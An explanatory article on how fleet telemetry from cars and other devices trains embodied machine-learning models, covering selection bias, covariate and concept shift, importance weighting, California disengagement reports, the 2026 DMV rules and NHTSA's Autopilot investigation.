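# Distribution shift in cars, appliances and robots trained on data from consumer devices

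## How data from owners' devices trains machines that act in the world

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a machine-learning model's training data and those in which the model is used. It can cause a translation program to produce a bad sentence when the input contains unfamiliar slang. The stakes are higher for an embodied model, a learned model whose outputs move or control something physical, such as a car, a robot vacuum cleaner or a heating system. Makers of these products often train the models on telemetry, which is the data a device records in use and sends back to its maker, including video, sensor logs, the owner's control inputs and crash notices. Telemetry pooled from many devices of one maker is called fleet data. The devices belong to customers in a consumer fleet and to the operator in a company fleet, such as a robotaxi service.

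Fleet data is appealing mostly for its volume. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, said the company's cars produce roughly 500 years of driving data a day. A fleet of that size encounters events every day that a test driver might wait years to see, such as a car ahead spinning into a barrier. But the sample is not random. It depends on who bought the device, who agreed to share data, where and when they used it, which moments the device selected to send and which of those somebody labelled. Any of these factors can leave a model well prepared for some situations and poorly prepared for others.

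### One turn of the loop

A device in use sends its maker a recording when events match an upload trigger, a rule that decides which moments to send. People or software then label the recording or discard it. The maker trains a new model on the recordings that remain and sends the model to the devices as an update, and the cycle repeats. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, call this arrangement a data flywheel and list versions of it at Aurora, Momenta, Rivian and Tesla. Tesla's is a usable example because its staff have described it in talks, a patent and a letter to a regulator.

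The data depends first on who buys the device. Millions of cars already had Tesla's cameras when Andrej Karpathy, then the company's AI chief, gave the conference talk covered in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). In a second talk titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) counted 1.3 million vehicles with the company's self-driving software. They were in the United States, Canada and Mexico, with South Korea, Australia, part of China and a few European countries added later. Recordings from such a fleet show the roads of people who could afford the car and lived where Tesla sells it.

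Those owners choose when to drive, so those who stay home in fog contribute no data on driving in it. Most of the data they do produce shows people on the highway minding their own business, which Elluswamy calls "boring."

Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* separates two kinds of camera recording. Fleet Learning recordings, which are meant for training, leave the car only if the owner has switched on data sharing. They last at most 30 seconds, and Tesla promises not to link them to the owner or the vehicle. Safety Event recordings, which the car captures automatically after a collision or an airbag deployment, carry the vehicle's identification number. Owners can therefore keep ordinary driving out of Tesla's data, but not serious crashes. Anonymity probably also makes it hard for a maker to check whether a small group of enthusiasts supplied most of its clips.

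Tesla supplements the data that owners volunteer with data from its own cars. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* describes cars that gather camera and sensor data to develop its driver assistance. Its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* states that vehicles in the invitation-only phase of its taxi service collect exterior camera data by default. Company cars can record situations that customers' cars miss, but only in the places where the company sends them.

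The upload trigger filters out the most data. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes one way to build a trigger, though Tesla's cars may use a different design. If the driving network has trouble with tunnel exits, for example, engineers gather a small set of examples, perhaps a hundred or a thousand images, and run them through the network already in the car. They train a small classifier on the learned features from an intermediate layer to score how likely a scene is to contain a tunnel exit. They then send the classifier to the fleet wirelessly, without changing the driving software. The car uploads its images when a score passes a threshold (0.5 and 0.7 are the patent's examples) and certain other conditions hold.

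Those other conditions can be the place, the time of day, the type of vehicle or a recent disengagement, which is a switch from automated to human driving by either the system or the person. In one example in the patent, the car collects data at most once every 30 minutes, and only after it has been moving for 20 minutes. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicates, but it excludes every trip shorter than 20 minutes and the first 20 minutes of every longer one, when most people are on the streets around their homes.

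A trigger's false positives are also easier to catch than its misses. A reviewer discards an image wrongly flagged as showing a tunnel, but if the classifier overlooks a real tunnel exit, the car sends no image and nobody learns of the error. Karpathy's patent describes a partial fix, in which the server can tell every car near a spot to send images regardless of the classifier's score once enough cars have reported an object there. This helps when some cars recognise the object and others see it from a bad angle. It helps much less when hardly any car recognises the object, and there is reason to expect such cases because the classifier uses features from the same network it is supposed to improve.

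Tesla pairs its triggers with what it calls shadow mode. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018, the company said that features in this mode "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls", so that engineers can see how they would have performed. According to TechTalks, Karpathy said the team ran a new object-detection network in shadow mode in customers' cars and compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. The team used disagreements to identify moments worth collecting. Over four months it developed more than 200 triggers, some of which detected inconsistencies between two cameras or between camera and radar, while others detected particular scenes, such as tunnel entrances or cars with objects on the roof.

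When someone at the conference asked whether the triggers could be generated automatically, Karpathy thought it would be very hard, because a person has to intuit that a tunnel is a challenge. The collection therefore depends on the problems engineers could anticipate, and the comparisons catch only some of the others. If the old network, the new network and the radar all miss the same thing and the driver does nothing unusual, no comparison triggers collection. Tesla had just begun to ship cars without radar, and those cars cannot detect disagreements between camera and radar. Shadow mode also cannot expose compounding error, in which small mistakes carry a vehicle into positions its training data never contained, because the silent network's choices do not affect where the car goes next.

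After a recording is triggered, the car still has to upload it. Tesla warns in its *Data Provision Disclosure* that battery power, connectivity and other constraints can limit the data it receives, and that the data may not capture an entire event. These losses are more likely to cluster in places with poor mobile coverage. Such places also have their own kinds of road, so the losses would do more harm there than if they were spread evenly.

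Labelling is the next step. The dataset Karpathy described held one million ten-second videos, about 2,800 hours in all, with six billion labelled objects. Most of the labels came from large networks that run offline. These networks can use later frames in a clip as well as earlier ones, so they can identify a blurred shape from frames where it is closer. The team checked the results against radar data, and people verified and corrected them. If the labelling network misreads a scene and no reviewer checks it, the error enters the training set. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue by engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, warns that wrong labels can put systematic errors into a model and also make its test results unreliable.

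Tesla's team trained a network through seven rounds of deploying it silently, collecting its errors, correcting the data and training it again. The target in 2021 was object detection, whereas the system Elluswamy described in 2026 is a single network that turns camera video into steering and acceleration. One way to train such a network is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what people did in recorded situations. The drivers then in effect label the data, so the choice of drivers determines which driving habits the model learns.

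The loop also supplies the tests for new software. The newsletter Dynamically Typed divides Tesla's process into six steps, in one of which engineers turn wrong predictions into new tests. Elluswamy adds that Tesla replays old failures in a simulator, itself a neural network, to check that newer software handles them. Both practices are good, but a failure that never set off a trigger does not become a test, and the simulator learned from the same data as the driving network. Elluswamy would answer that engineers can go beyond what the fleet recorded by adding invented hazards to a simulated scene, such as a car that cuts in. This does help, but only with the hazards engineers think of.

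After an update, owners use their cars slightly differently. They may switch the driving system on in places where they used to drive themselves, or stop correcting it where it has improved. The next round of recordings therefore includes changes in driving that the previous model caused.

### Selection bias, covariate shift and concept shift

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the data a maker collects and the population that the data should represent. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, and either can occur without the other. A maker could sample last year's traffic perfectly and still face a shift this year. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so a detector would tend to class them as pedestrians. Conversely, a fleet of wealthy suburban owners is a biased sample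 of all drivers, but the bias may do no harm if only such owners ever use the model.

In covariate shift, the mix of situations x changes between training and use, so that p_train(x) differs from p_use(x), while the right response y to each situation, p(y|x), stays the same. Sikar and Garcez (2024) give a small, clean example in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*. They trained steering networks on drives in a simulator, then changed the brightness of saved frames by adding the same amount to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. This changed neither the road in each frame nor the correct steering angle. The network could only just follow the correct angle with 80 added, and it was plainly no longer steering with 120 added, because it had learned to steer in pictures of a certain brightness.

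In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. For example, drivers may turn right on a red light after a full stop in most of the United States, but not in most of Europe. In Europe, a model trained on American driving receives a familiar input that requires a different response, so more American data will not help.

Upload triggers can blur this distinction. If nearly all the foggy clips in a dataset come from a trigger that fires on hard braking, fog and hard braking will appear together in almost all of those clips, because the clips without braking stayed in the cars. A network trained on them could treat fog as a reason to brake hard. Because the trigger selected clips by the response as well as the situation, p(y|x) in the training set differs from p(y|x) on the road, even though nothing about fog has changed. Elluswamy names false correlations of this general kind as a central difficulty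 for a network that must reduce about two billion units of input to two actions. Triggers that respond to driver behaviour or to disengagements therefore need particular care, and a maker can protect itself by also collecting some clips at random.

### Reweighting, and an invented example

If the shift is purely covariate, there is a standard correction. Give each training example an importance weight:

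w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Each situation x is weighted by w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x), so situations that are more common in use than in the training data count for more, and over-represented ones count for less. If f(x) is the failure rate in situation x, the average failure rate in use is the sum of p_use(x) f(x) over all situations. This equals the sum of p_train(x) w(x) f(x), which the maker can estimate from the training data alone. The same weights can be applied to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

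In an example with invented figures, a car's software fails once per million miles in clear air and 40 times per million miles in fog.

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training miles | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of miles in use | 95% | 5% |
| Failures per million miles | 1 | 40 |
| Importance weight | 0.955 | 10 |

Based on the mix of weather in the training data, the maker expects 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 40 = 1.195 failures per million miles. The actual rate in use is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95, about two and a half times as many. The rate is higher only because the mix of weather has changed, since the software is no worse than before in either kind of weather.

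Weighting brings the estimate back to 2.95 but makes it less precise. Each foggy clip now counts ten times, which also magnifies the effect of chance in which foggy clips the maker collected. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a million clips, the weights add up to one million and their squares to about 1,407,000, so the effective sample size is roughly 711,000. This means the million weighted clips carry about as much information as 711,000 clips drawn from the real mix.

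Reweighting works well for moderate shifts, but less well when the situation is rarer in the training data. If fog had made up 0.01% of the training clips, each foggy clip would need a weight of 500, the effective sample would fall to about 39,000, and the model would have only 100 clips from which to learn about fog. With no foggy clips at all, the method fails, because the formula divides by zero and there is no clip to weight. No calculation on the existing data can show how the car behaves in a situation that the data does not contain. The maker has to collect data on that situation, simulate it, or keep the car out of it.

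Rare failures are a problem even where the clips exist. In the invented example, a million training miles include 5,000 miles of fog, in which the maker should expect 0.2 failures. The chance of seeing none is about four in five, and in that case counting each fog failure ten times would not help. To see ten fog failures on average, the maker would need about 50 million miles of the same mix.

The maker also has to know the weights. Each step of the loop keeps a given kind of moment with some probability. If the loop draws on the same driving that the model will face, the correct weight for that kind of moment is inversely proportional to the probability that it passes every step. Tesla sets its own triggers and could log how often they fire, so it could correct for that part of the selection. It does not control whether owners decline to share data or stay at home in bad weather, so it would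 have to measure those probabilities some other way.

Engineers often reach a similar result by resampling, which means repeating some kinds of clips and dropping others. Abrecht and colleagues point out that resampling can reflect severity as well as frequency. For example, a team may want wheelchair users to appear more often in the data than on the street because failing to detect one is so serious. A training set that differs from what cars encounter on the road is therefore not flawed for that reason alone, and triggers are designed to create such a difference. Abrecht and colleagues also caution that adding data for rare cases can change performance on common ones, possibly for the worse, so the effect needs to be tested.

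### How failures come to light

Outsiders rarely see the training data. They see failures, mainly through official channels, each of which counts something different.

A disengagement is the mildest signal. It may mean that the software was about to drive the car into something, that the driver was nervous, or that the car had reached the edge of the area it was built for. The number of disengagements therefore depends on the drivers and the roads as much as on the software.

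In a recall, a maker formally announces a safety defect and remedies it. In the United States, the maker files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. The report identifies the affected vehicles, describes the defect, explains how the company recognised it and sets out the remedy. The remedy for a software defect is often an over-the-air update, so the car may not need to go to a workshop.

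NHTSA investigations move in stages. Staff screen complaints and crash reports, and if a pattern looks serious, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the maker for data. They can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which involves more detailed study and sometimes tests. If the analysis points to a defect, the agency can request a recall and, if the maker refuses, move towards ordering one. Many makers recall the vehicles before that point. NHTSA may also open a recall query to check whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles or fixed the problem.

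The Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems and SAE Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires constant human supervision. The current terms are in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 2 crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company must report it within five days of learning of the crash. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle is towed away also counts, and companies report lesser damage monthly.

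NHTSA notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts it, and that carmakers with better telemetry may report more crashes because they find out about more of them. The agency advises against treating the reports as representative of all crashes. They also don't include mileage, so they can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates per mile.

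### From a failure back to the data

Suppose a recall report says that a car's software may fail to detect stopped vehicles in fog. The cause could be too few foggy clips in the training data, mislabelled foggy clips, a camera that cannot distinguish a grey car from the fog, or a detection threshold that engineers raised to stop the car from braking for shadows. Abrecht and colleagues use the terms of an industry safety standard to describe how such failures happen. A weakness in the network goes unnoticed until some condition triggers it, and the network then gives a wrong output, which may or may not lead to dangerous behaviour by the car. In one of their examples, a detector has never seen a certain sign that orders drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the car still stops and nobody learns of the gap. They also stress that very different triggering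 conditions can produce the same wrong output, and that each may need its own remedy.

A recall report identifies a defect, the vehicles that have it and what the maker will do about it, so it doesn't need to describe the training data. The remedy seldom shows whether that data caused the defect, because one update can include new training clips, a new threshold and new code, and any of them may be the reason the failures stop. Crash reports under the Standing General Order also give the road surface, the object struck and a narrative. But companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. An outsider would most want these details to judge whether the car had met something missing from its training data.

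Claims that link a failure to biased training data need labels for the strength of their evidence. A link is *documented* if the maker or a regulator states it, or if an experiment demonstrates it. It is *inferred* if the evidence is consistent with it but nobody has stated it. The fog recall above would be an example if the maker had sold most of its cars in dry places. A link is *not shown* if it has no such support, though it may still be true.

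To document the link, researchers could train the same network twice, once with the missing clips and once without, and keep everything else the same. They would then test both versions on the same foggy roads. They can do this with public recordings and their own models, but the result would cover only those models. For a commercial fleet, the maker holds the clips and the network.

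## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Under rules dating from 2014, any company testing automated cars on California's public roads had to report its disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year. The DMV published the reports, and researchers studied them heavily, partly because they were easy to get. Disengagements can point to distribution shift, since a safety driver often takes over when a car meets something it handles badly. But the reports include almost no consumer fleets, and they leave out the uneventful driving around each takeover, which makes it hard to tell whether a situation was difficult for the software or merely common.

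### What companies had to report

According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024), each entry had nine fields by 2023, including the date, the vehicle, the type of road and who started the disengagement (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). The company also described the cause in its own words and reported its test miles separately.

According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies did not have to report on simulation, driving on private roads, testing outside the state, any system below SAE Level 3, or service under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer its cars commercially. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the human does not have to watch the road while the system drives.

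Because deployment was exempt from reporting, a company's miles left the record as it moved from testing to ordinary service. This may be one reason the totals vary so much. Companies reported over 9 million miles for the year to November 2023 and 4,498,066 for the next, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). For the year to November 2025, they again reported more than 9 million. Companies also joined and left the programme. In the 2024 reports, 20 permit holders had done no testing on public roads, and nine had left.

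The Level 3 threshold mattered most for consumer fleets. Most driver assistance that carmakers sell to the public is Level 2, so an owner could switch it off in alarm at the same junction every morning and the DMV would receive no report.

### Tesla's filings

Tesla was among the first companies to get a California testing permit, so it had to file every year. It reported test miles in only two of the ten years from 2016 to 2025.

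| Reporting year | Autonomous test miles | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 550 | Four prototypes, mainly to film a demonstration |
| 2017 | 0 | No testing in autonomous mode "as defined by California law" |
| 2018 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 12.2 | One demonstration run, no disengagements |
| 2020 to 2025 | 0 in every year | |

The entries for 2016, 2018 and 2019 come from Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, and Electrek also quoted the 2017 filing. Electrek put the 2016 mileage at just over 500. The table's more exact figure is derived from the total of 562 miles since 2016 given in NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock As Tesla Fails To Apply*. The six empty years at the end of the table come from Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026).

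The public record of Tesla's automated driving in California in 2019 was a single trip around Palo Alto. Tesla's letter to the DMV for that year, which Electrek reproduced, explains why the record was so small. The company relied instead on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars that ran new features in shadow mode, and had collected "billions of miles" of driving data from them. It wrote that "virtually all customers consent" to this. If so, refusals kept few owners out of the fleet that year, although a car can run software in shadow mode without sending its maker much video.

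In January 2022, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the company's software counted as autonomous, citing recent updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Classifying the software as autonomous would have made its crashes and disengagements public. Tesla maintained that the features "require a fully attentive driver" and continued to report zeros in its filings.

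Tesla can collect data on such events through its upload triggers, but outsiders never got a comparable list. The other reports cover company fleets with paid test drivers on routes the company chose, so they are weak evidence about cars owned by consumers.

### Nuro's fall from 2,044 to 646 miles

The final reports show that a disengagement rate reveals little by itself. Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology for a planned Uber robotaxi, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 (103 disengagements in 210,544 miles) and 646 in 2025 (244 in 157,561 miles), according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group opposed to a ballot measure sponsored by Uber, called the results "unsuccessful".

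Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2025 mileage, and random variation would typically change that number by about nine. A change in the software may be the cause, but Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, list several other things that can affect the rate.

A change in routes could be one reason Nuro's average miles per disengagement fell between 2024 and 2025. The reports give the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, and disengagements are likely to be more frequent on city streets than on motorways. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nuro's software had a disengagement every 10,000 miles on motorways and every 500 miles on city streets in both years. If city streets made up 20% of its miles in 2024 and 76% in 2025, the average would fall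 from about 2,080 miles to about 650 without any change in the software, which is almost exactly the fall Nuro reported.

A car with a newly developed component will probably also disengage more often than a finished one. Nuro was working with Uber and the carmaker Lucid to launch a robotaxi in San Francisco, so harder streets and new equipment are both plausible explanations, though Consumer Watchdog's totals can't confirm either.

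Disengagement counts also depend on the test drivers. Some take over sooner than others, and a team may intervene less as it comes to trust a car, even if the car has not improved. A company that hires new drivers or tells its drivers to be careful could see more disengagements without the car getting worse.

What counts as a disengagement can also change. A company may adjust the threshold at which its software hands over control, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that some manufacturers did not report manual takeovers they considered unnecessary. If one of them began reporting these takeovers, its performance would suddenly appear to get worse.

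The individual entries allow a partial check. If test drivers became more cautious, they should take over more often, while the number of disengagements started by the system should stay about the same. A sudden jump on one date would suggest a new software version, route or instruction, and a change in the wording of the descriptions might point to a new reporting practice. The entries aren't enough to distinguish harder streets from worse software, because both could raise every kind of disengagement on city streets. Distinguishing them would require the mileage on each type of road.

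Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, and the DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for them. Zoox reported 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles, or one in about 60,700, compared with one in about 19,200 for Waymo. With so few events, Zoox's underlying rate could reasonably be anywhere from one in roughly 39,000 miles to one in roughly 99,000. The mileages Consumer Watchdog lists for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro add up to only about half of the DMV's total for all companies, so the list may leave out driverless testing.

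The disengagement rate counts manual takeovers that prevented a collision together with those that did not. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five of the reported manual takeovers would otherwise have ended in a collision.

### What studies of the causes found

Several groups have tried to get more information from the written descriptions. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) has the largest sample of the studies covered here. Zhang, Yang and Zhou gathered reports from 2014 to 2020, removed descriptions of fewer than five words and repetitive entries from Apple and Uber, and kept 14,282 descriptions. Three student workers marked causes and effects in the text, and their labels were used to train a language model to extract them. The researchers also compared causes with who initiated the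 disengagement, using 9,511 disengagements.

| Cause | Started by the system | Started by the test driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 322 | 998 | 1,320 |
| Localisation and mapping | 106 | 221 | 327 |
| Planning | 775 | 1,423 | 2,198 |
| Control | 71 | 2,291 | 2,362 |
| General system faults | 429 | 560 | 989 |
| The test driver | 0 | 1,534 | 1,534 |
| Other drivers and vehicles | 1 | 337 | 338 |
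| Environment | 38 | 185 | 223 |
| Other | 8 | 212 | 220 |

Test drivers started 82% of these disengagements. Perception (detecting what is around the car) accounts for 14% of the total, planning (choosing what to do next) for 23%, and control (steering and braking to carry out the plan) for 25%. The software started about a third of the disengagements caused by planning but only 3% of those caused by control. Apparently, a car that steers badly seldom hands over to the driver on its own, so a person has to notice the problem.

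Zhang and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Banerjee and colleagues, who sorted 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes from 2014 to 2017 by matching keywords. They likewise found that the main causes were faults in perception, decisions and control, which they traced to the cars' machine-learning systems.

Ward analysed the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports, which contained only 312 different descriptions. A program grouped these by topic into eight clusters, which Ward named by hand. The largest cluster held 3,566 disengagements. In 1,926 of them, 29% of the year's total, the software had wrongly predicted what would happen and so made a poor plan. This figure may not show how often prediction failed, because companies wrote from templates, and one company that reused the same sentence and drove many test miles could account for much of it.

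These categories are ambiguous evidence of distribution shift, because a wrong prediction could come from a gap in the training data or from a tracker that lost a cyclist behind a van. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a planning error may begin with bad sensor data, and that nobody can identify the underlying cause from the DMV's data. One description that Ward reproduces gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue".

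The environment category is also a poor guide to how much unusual weather and roads matter. It contains only 2% of the disengagements in Zhang's table, but if rain interferes with a camera, a company can reasonably attribute the failure to perception. Companies may also have avoided testing in bad weather, in which case a low count is little evidence of how the cars would perform in it. And the reports omit any mistake that neither the driver nor the software noticed.

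The studies show which part of the software the companies blamed for these disengagements and how often a human had to step in, but they do not show a link to biased training data. To test for one, a researcher would need to know how common each situation was in the training data, in the test miles and among the failures. The reports cover only the failures and describe them loosely.

### Telling a change in the roads from a change in the car

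A company with full driving logs can do much better. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (August 2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi present a method that detects whether the mix of situations in road tests has changed, finds where it changed, and corrects a performance figure for the change.

The main experiment used about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another vehicle cut in. A neural network compressed each recording into 64 numbers, placing similar manoeuvres close together. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from those numbers which of two periods a recording came from. If the mix of situations has not changed between the periods, the classifier can do no better than chance. If its accuracy is *a*, then 2(*a* − ½) is a minimum estimate of the largest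 gap between the two periods in the share of any group of situations.

With the software version held fixed, region mattered far more than time. The classifier was right 66.5% of the time for different regions in the same week, a gap of 33 percentage points, and 53.3% of the time for different weeks in the same region, a gap of about 7 points.

The method makes a correction only when the difference is moderate, meaning that the classifier's accuracy is between roughly 51% and 60% after allowing for sampling error. It then checks each recording's nearest neighbours. If the classifier assigns most of a neighbourhood to one period and a statistical test confirms the imbalance, the method marks that region as changed. Between weeks, it found more U-turns, a different number of large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the test car.

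The correction is a local form of importance weighting. If a changed region *k* holds a share *p_k* of the recordings in the first period and *q_k* in the second, each first-period recording there gets the weight

w_k = min(q_k / p_k, B)

where *B* is a cap that stops a few rare recordings from dominating. Recordings outside the changed regions keep a weight of 1. The corrected figure is the weighted average over the first period, which should predict the average in the second.

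Leaving most weights alone limits variance. If the change in the mix shifts the average by Δ, an uncorrected estimate from *n* recordings has an expected squared error of Δ² + σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the measure. Ideal weights remove Δ² but usually replace σ² with a larger value, so correction is worthwhile only if it removes more squared bias than it adds variance.

In a synthetic test with a known answer, the correction removed 71% of the error. The test on real recordings measured how often the ride became uncomfortable, by an in-house definition. Corrected rates from one week came within 0.96% and 0.50% of the rates in two other weeks. Those errors are small, but the uncorrected rates were already close. In one comparison between weeks they were 6.24% and 6.08%, a difference of less than 3%.

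A second test covered all kinds of traffic on three consecutive days, with about 90,000 recordings a day. The first day's rate of uncomfortable events differed from the rates on the other two days by 4.21% and 6.49%, and the correction reduced these gaps to 0.63% and 0.97%. But the rate was only about 1.1%, or about 1,000 events a day, and chance alone would typically move such a count by about 3%. The differences between the days could be mostly chance, and agreement to within 1% is closer than the data can support. Data from more days would show whether the correction works as well as it seems to here. The method is also sensitive to its settings, and found no changed regions when it used 128 numbers per recording instead of 64.

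Even so, this is the right kind of test for Nuro's fall. If Nuro's recordings from 2024, weighted to match the mix of 2025, still gave far fewer takeovers than the 2025 recordings, harder routes could not explain the difference. But the 64 numbers partly describe how the test car itself moved, so a new software version that drives differently would look like a change in the traffic. Lu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the version fixed, so they have not yet shown that the method can compare two versions. Also, if Nuro had moved to very different streets, the shift might be as large as the one between regions, where the method stops without correcting anything.

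Nobody could try any of this with the DMV's reports, which contain no recordings of ordinary driving.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules for automated vehicles that ended disengagement reporting. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with routine and precautionary takeovers.

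Companies had pressed for the change. They opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, the California DMV had already accepted their proposal to report system failures instead. The companies stood to benefit from publishing fewer embarrassing numbers, but they were right that the old figure was hard to interpret.

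Several measures take its place:

| Measure | What companies report |
|---|---|
| System failures | Cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | Cases where a driverless car stops and can't carry on by itself |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher |
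| Mileage | Miles in autonomous mode |
| Crashes | Crashes in California that fall under NHTSA's Standing General Order |
| Traffic violations | Notices that police officers issue when an automated car breaks the law |

The reports on failures, immobilisations, braking and mileage begin after a 120-day transition period. Companies must file failures and mileage monthly instead of annually. Each failure report gives the time, the coordinates and a cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather, the road surface, construction and other road users. A researcher could match the coordinates with weather records or road maps, which was not possible with the old reports because they gave only the type of road. The braking threshold also means that the count no longer depends on the test driver's temperament. In February the California DMV described mileage and immobilisation reports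 that would cover deployment as well as testing, so commercial service might no longer be missing from the record.

The new rules filter out many unnecessary takeovers by nervous drivers, but probably also some of the takeovers that would reveal most about gaps in the training data. Suppose a test car approaches a street festival, treats the crowd as ordinary pedestrians and keeps going, and the driver brakes. Every component may have worked as designed, but the software had not learned to handle the situation and gave no sign of trouble. The old rules counted this as a disengagement. Now the company has to decide whether it was a "malfunction or degradation", and it could reasonably decide that it wasn't.

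Reports of hard braking only partly make up for this. They can reveal a car that brakes for a shadow, but not one that fails to brake for a person, and the speed limit excludes most residential streets. The DMV had proposed that companies explain what contributed to each braking event, then dropped the idea as too much work. Companies must still name the type of object the system reacted to, but that classification comes from the system and may be the mistake that made the car brake.

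The break also ends the only long series. If system failures rise in 2027, there will be no earlier figure to compare them with, and Nuro's 646 miles will never be updated under the same definition.

Owners' cars remain outside the rules as long as their software counts as Level 2. The new text specifies what the DMV may use to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, including the maker's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. A maker seeking to run a driverless service must complete 50,000 test miles in a light vehicle with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy. Tesla has reported 562 miles, about 1% of the 50,000 required with a safety driver.

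## Tesla Autopilot: which crashes the cars report and where owners use it

California's reports left out owners' Teslas, but a federal investigation covered them. From 2021 to 2024, NHTSA examined crashes involving Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which follows the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The case, known as EA22002 in its later stage, led to a recall over weak driver monitoring. Its closing papers also describe which crashes Tesla learns of, which matters to anyone who trains or tests a model on crash data.

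### The 956 crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. For the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, they studied video, event recorders and data logs. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

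| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver overrode Autosteer, apparently by accident, and cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| A test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving was involved | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
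| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| The evidence was inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The agency's conclusions in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, concern the first three groups, 467 crashes in all.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people, and the drivers usually had time to act. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where NHTSA could work out when it came into view, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with a record of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

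These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and Autosteer switched off if they persisted. This could discourage them from taking part in the driving.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars. The remedy strengthened driver warnings and aimed to reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. NHTSA then opened a recall query, which was still under way in May 2026, according to Reuters (2026).

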